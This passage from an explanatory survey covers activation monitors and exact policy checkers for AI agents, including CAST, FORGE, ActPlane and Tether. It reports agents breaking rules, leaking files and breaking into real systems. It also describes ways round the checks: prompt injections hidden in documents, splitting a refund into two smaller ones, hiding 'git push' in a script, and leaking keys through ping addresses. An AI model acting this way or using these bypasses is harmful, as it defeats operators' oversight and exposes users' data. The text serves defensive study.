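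Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Gao tested activation detectors on an agent that had read malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One detector scored a harmful attempt above a harmless one 92% of the time. But at the threshold chosen for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the instructions at least once. Two other detectors, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, produced 18.7% and 20.0%. GAVEL scores about 99% on the same ranking measure, but operators would still have to test its thresholds on their own traffic.

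In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) use software to learn the logical rule from labelled examples. On 24 classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, their rules averaged 3.5 logical operations and 80.5% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the best detectors without a readable rule. The rules did slightly better than a detector using 16,000 features when the answer depended on which concepts a text contained, but 5.6 percentage points worse when it depended on how parts of the text relate to each other. GAVEL's tax rule has the same limitation, since it ignores how the threat relates to the tax. Spanioli and David also point out that a correct logical rule still gives wrong answers if its features miss a concept or respond to an irrelevant one.

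### Changing activations when a condition holds

An earlier method both detects a concept and changes the model's behaviour. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, call it CAST. It uses two directions in the space of activations. The condition vector distinguishes, for example, harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the behaviour vector distinguishes refusals from compliant answers. At the chosen layers, the software computes

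new activations = old activations + f × α × v

where v is the behaviour vector and α sets the strength of the change. The switch f is 1 if the activations meet the condition and 0 otherwise. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting the threat direction (4, 2) from the average threat at (5, 4) gives (1, 2), the harmless average.

Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, refused 19.3% of harmful prompts without CAST and 83.3% with it. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. CAST can also combine conditions, as in "if the prompt is about hate speech or legal advice, refuse", or negate them, as in "if it is not about health, refuse".

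Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are a harder test. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected harmful prompts that eight open models had answered, then generated variations and similar harmless prompts. In the main experiments, on four of these models, CAST raised the refusal rate for harmful prompts from 18–40%, depending on the model, to 58–83%. But with CAST, Llama 3.1 8B also refused 29% of the similar harmless prompts, up from 3%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by only 0.07 points, so an operator who checked only that score would not have noticed the extra refusals.

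Part of the damage may come from changing more activations than necessary. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) changes only the activation values that distinguish the unwanted concept and currently look typical of it. Gemma 3 4B continued test prompts with toxic text 6.5% of the time without steering, 3.7% with CAST, and 2.1% with CAST and GAPS together. Adding GAPS barely affected the model's MMLU score.

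In Rozenfeld and colleagues' comparison, CAST's condition check flagged 60% of the harmless conversations on related subjects. They had adapted the check to judge whole dialogues, whereas Lee and colleagues had tested it on single prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how well CAST works in its original use.

### Access to the model

GAVEL has to read activations from several layers while the model runs, and CAST also has to change them. An operator running an open model on its own hardware can do this, as can a provider with its own models. *AASE* (2026), a framework listed by Google Research, includes a component that uses activations to enforce company policies.

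A shop that rents its assistant and receives only text might instead feed the conversation to a small open model and apply GAVEL to that model's activations. The main experiments seem to have worked similarly, since GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations and the monitored models apparently only read them. The shop would have to run a second model, and because the detectors would respond to how that model represents the text, they could miss anything in the assistant's computation that doesn't show in its words.

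## Checking an agent's actions before they run

Judge models and activation detectors can misclassify a text, even when the rules built on them are exact. A tool call needs much less interpretation. For example, a program can determine exactly whether a refund exceeds $200 from the call's name and typed arguments. The result is the same whether the model made a mistake, acted on a customer's lie or followed an instruction hidden in a document.

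### A refund of $250

AWS offers such a checker for agents that reach their tools through its AgentCore service. In December 2025 AWS published a sample rule for a refund tool, written in Cedar. This is a simplified version:

```
permit(principal, action == "process_refund", resource)
when { principal.role == "refund-agent" && context.input.amount < 200 };
```

The rule permits a refund if the user has the role "refund-agent" and the amount is below $200. Suppose the shop adopts it for a refund tool that counts in dollars, and the assistant wants to pay $250 for order 1043. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* and AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* describe what happens:

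1. The model requests `process_refund` with the arguments `order_id: "1043"` and `amount: 250`.
2. A gateway, which is a program between the agent and its tools, intercepts the request and passes it to the policy engine.
3. The engine looks for a rule that permits the call. The only rule for this tool requires an amount below 200, so it does not apply. The engine denies any call that no rule permits.
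4. The gateway does not forward the request, so the payment software never receives it.
5. The gateway returns an error with the text "Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement" and adds that no policy applies to the request.

The model reads the error and continues. It may tell the customer that a staff member has to approve the refund, but only if its instructions include this, because the error does not mention approval. It may also request two refunds of $125, and the rule would permit both because an ordinary Cedar rule checks only the current request.

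Some rules therefore need a record of earlier calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes such rules, written in an extension of Cedar called Dogwood. The engine records each session's events and checks them on every request. According to InfoQ (2026), rules for handing work from one agent to another were still on Dogwood's roadmap in August 2026.

### Rules about where data came from

AgentSpec and Progent, two research systems from 2025, check an agent's tool calls against declared rules before the calls run. But it may be impossible to tell from the call alone whether it is safe. An email to an outside address may be harmless, or it may contain a shop's customer list in a form that no keyword search would catch. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which also takes into account what the agent read before it wrote the email.

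FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result, and notes which earlier events each one may depend on. The user declares rules in Datalog, a logical language from database research. This one, with some names changed for readability, stops an agent from sending out secrets under the influence of an untrusted document:

```
Deny(x)      :- SendsOutside(x), Untrusted(x), Secret(x).

Untrusted(x) :- CameFromOutside(x).
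Untrusted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Untrusted(y).

Secret(x)    :- Confidential(x).
Secret(x)    :- DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The first line denies an action if it sends something outside and depends on both untrusted input and secret data. The other lines pass the two labels from each event to every event that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

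Suppose a member of staff asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's document, which contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger:

| Event | Untrusted | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the supplier's document | Yes | No |
| It reads the customer list | Yes | Yes |
| It tries to email an outside address | Yes | Yes |

FORGE blocks the email whether or not the model recognised the instruction as an attack. In a small test of this kind, GPT-4.1-mini sent a top-secret file to the attacker in all five trials, even though its prompt told it not to leak data. With the rule in place, no file was leaked in five trials, and the agent still completed a legitimate email task every time.

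The labels also follow data from one agent to another, because a message between agents is an event like any other. Palumbo and colleagues tested an approval rule on a five-agent system that assesses whether a type of drug is linked to a health problem. Under the rule, an agent may query the US drug regulator's database only for a user with the right role, and only after obtaining approval in its own current session.

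Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. FORGE blocked all 40 attempts when it was enabled, and the agents then asked for approval and tried again. They reached the right conclusion in all 15 trials with and without FORGE, but it increased the average trial time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. Most of the delay came from the repeated attempts, since a typical check takes less than a millisecond.

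### Commands that hide what they do

FORGE can also stop a coding agent from publishing code until security scans have passed. It recognises the attempt by finding `git push` in a terminal command. If the agent put `git push` in a script and ran the script, the command would contain only the script's name, so the call's name and typed arguments would no longer show that it publishes code.

*ActPlane* moves the check into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Any program has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, even if a script launched it. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, give a rule that stops an agent from committing code until the project's tests pass. Adapted to a project in the programming language Python, it looks like this:

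```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule commit-needs-tests:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
                  since write "**/*.py"
  because "The tests must pass first. Run pytest."
```

A commit adds a set of changes to the project's history. The rule stops any commit the agent starts, directly or through a script, unless the tests have passed since the last change to a Python file. The `kill` effect ends the process just after it starts, while `block` makes the kernel refuse an operation before it happens.

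The rule requires only that some `pytest` command succeed, so it would apparently accept a test of one small part of the project. A program that makes commits without using `git` would bypass the rule, a limitation that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge for rules that match commands.

In a test on 190 recorded coding sessions, 114 of which led up to a violation, ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. A judge model, a pattern matcher and another system that tracks data each detected between 34% and 40%, but these three saw only tool calls. Most of the difference came from violations inside scripts and other files. ActPlane slowed the agent's work by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded.

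When the agent received the explanation after `because`, it went on to comply after 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% when the kernel only refused the operation. The shop should therefore replace AWS's "no policy applies" with a message that tells the assistant how to get approval.

### What Tether proves

*Tether* also observes what commands do, and adds mathematical proofs about the policy. In the main example from Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, an agent may upload a status report but not a confidential file called `servers.csv`. It runs three commands:

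1. It uploads `report.txt`. Tether allows this because the report is public.
2. It copies `servers.csv` over `report.txt`. Tether allows the copy but now labels the report as sensitive.
3. It uploads `report.txt` again. Tether denies this, although the command is identical to the first.

Tether runs a command on a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests, to find out what the command does before it can do harm. It translates the recorded system calls, which are the command's requests to the kernel, into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits all of these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests; otherwise it discards both.

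Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove, among other things, that adding a more permissive rule to a policy never cancels an existing denial and that the order of the rules makes no difference. They also proved that the 24-rule policy in their experiments guarantees seven safety properties for permitted action sequences of any length. One is that an agent that starts without secret data never receives any.

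The proofs start from the simple actions and do not cover the translation from system calls. If Tether missed a copy, the report would keep its public label, and the proof would apply to a sequence of actions that never took place. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by moving data between files in many ways and comparing Tether's labels with the correct ones. They also had a model attack the system. Early versions overlooked hard links, which give a file a second name, and 40% of the attacks succeeded, but none succeeded after two rounds of repairs.

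On two collections of recorded agent sessions, Tether stopped all 344 attacks and interrupted 4.7% of 1,590 harmless sessions. With the same policy, Auto Mode, the model-based monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, stopped 89.2% of the attacks and interrupted 3.5% of the harmless sessions.

The perfect score covers only sessions in which Tether can model every action. This excludes sessions with background programs, database queries, or attacks that depend on meaning, such as inserting malicious code into a file the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by running it on benchmark sessions, so the score does not measure how well the policy would handle unfamiliar attacks.

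### Silent violations on an airline's database

Blocking a bad action prevents harm but might leave the agent unable to finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured whether simple checks help or hinder an agent. It used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an agent to book, change or cancel flights. The agent has the airline's policy in its prompt, and the benchmark examines the final state of the database.

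The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request. If the agent cancels a booking when the policy forbids it, the tool still reports success. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, failed most of the tasks, and 78% of its failures left the database wrong without producing an error message.

Reddy and colleagues added four checks, each a short program that reads the proposed call and the database. If a check fails, the agent gets the reason instead of a result. To see whether the rejections were justified, they compared them with the benchmark's reference solutions:

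| Check | What it rejects | Rejections | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that is not eligible | 161 | 161 |
| Read first | Changing a record the agent has not read | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for bags or removing them | 42 | 2 |
| Passengers | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The agent attempted each of 50 tasks five times. A second experiment repeated the comparison with 15 new attempts per task. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts:

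| Model and tasks | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all tasks | 29.6 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, second experiment | 30.8 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 26 tasks where a check rejected something | 13.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, the other 24 tasks | 46.7 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5.2, all tasks | 61.2 | 71.6 |

Most of the gain came from tasks in which a check intervened, which is consistent with the checks having caused it. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of the tasks in all five attempts with the checks and 8% without them. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The cancellation check uses the booking data rather than the customer's claims, and agents with the checks handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts. Agents without them succeeded at most once in 16.

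The GPT-5.2 result comes from a single experiment, but Palumbo and colleagues found something similar when they tested FORGE on the same airline benchmark. GPT-5.2's score rose from 63.0% to 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 78.5% to 86.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Two of these three stronger models still broke the airline's rules often enough for exact checks to help.

The checks also failed in several ways. The baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42, and removing it raised the success rate. In one task, the agent was repeatedly rejected and never found a permitted alternative, so it failed all five attempts. GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks with the checks than without them. The software also lets a call through if a check crashes.

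On the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden changes, the checks did not significantly change the success rate, which fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a faulty check blocked corrected requests. On a different tool-use benchmark, a check that the requested item exists rejected nothing in 200 tasks. Such checks are therefore worth adding where a tool would otherwise carry out a forbidden request.

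The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from blocking and how much from the explanations. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating the same four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. They also tested the checks on the same tasks they had used to write them.

### Strict rules and legitimate work

In the airline tasks, a forbidden change usually spoils the attempt anyway, so a correct block costs nothing. It is different when a policy forbids actions merely because they might be the result of an attack. Palumbo and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. The agent, GPT-4o, received the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which itself reduces attacks. The table gives percentages for 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, averaged over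 five runs:

| Enforcement | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 14.1 |
| A model selects the permitted tools for each request | 73.4 | 3.1 |
| FORGE, rules for each action and its arguments | 62.5 | 0.9 |
| FORGE, no important action after reading untrusted text | 33.2 | 0.6 |

The strictest policy more than halved the number of completed tasks. If a user asks the agent to read a bill and pay it, this policy blocks the payment because the agent has read a document from outside. The policy in the third row can permit the payment if the user asked for it and the recipient passes a further test. Under that policy, the agent completed almost twice as many tasks as under the strictest one, and hardly any more attacks got through, but it still completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it did without enforcement.

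Part of the problem is that nobody can tell which parts of its input a model used, so FORGE treats each new message as depending on everything the model has read. Once the assistant has seen both the supplier's document and the customer list, the rule against leaks would stop it from sending an outsider any email, even one about parking. One of Tether's false alarms is similar. An agent searches a whole disk for a word, and because the search opens secret files, Tether treats the agent as having read them.

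Model-written rules can also be too broad. Zheng and colleagues had a model write ActPlane rules for 361 workplace tasks from the task descriptions alone. The rules stopped 78 of the 106 runs that had been unsafe without them, but they also fired on 16% of the tasks that had been safe.

### Conditions for an exact guarantee

A checker can stop only the actions that pass through it. AWS's policies apply to calls that go through the gateway, so they wouldn't stop an assistant that could reach the payment software directly. The policies also cover only tools. The Model Context Protocol, the standard that the gateway uses, also lets an agent read documents called resources, and the gateway always allows this. If the shop provided its order records as resources, no policy would stop the assistant from reading another customer's order. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity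 incidents* (September 2026) describes how Claude models broke into real systems in 2026 after a misconfiguration connected supposedly simulated cybersecurity tests to the internet.

The assistant's reply to the customer is not a tool call either. In the AgentDojo test, FORGE did not check the agent's final reply, and the attacks that still had an effect worked through it.

The rule also has to be right, and even a one-line rule is easy to get slightly wrong. AWS's sample rule denies a refund of exactly $200, which the shop allows without approval. The rule also doesn't specify dollars or cents, so if the shop applied it unchanged to a tool that counts in cents, the rule would block every refund of $2 or more. FORGE's airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking, but accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation, so a customer who confirmed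 a new booking would satisfy the rule for a later cancellation.

The facts a rule relies on must also be correct. A rule about approvals is useless if the assistant can write the approval record itself, and a rule about earlier calls needs a complete log of them.

Finally, the tool must do only what its name suggests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many commands that can send data, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker.

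A tool's developer can also hide harmful behaviour on purpose. A rule that permits a tool by name would treat its harmless and malicious versions alike, so *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) examines each tool before an agent may use it, comparing the tool's description with the system calls it makes and its effects in a trial run. Ravindran and Deochake tested this on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants with unchanged descriptions. The software classified 14 of the 16 correctly, and the published scores imply that it missed two malicious tools and rejected no harmless ones. Analysing the source code as well exposed more risky behaviour, but it also led the software to reject more harmless tools.
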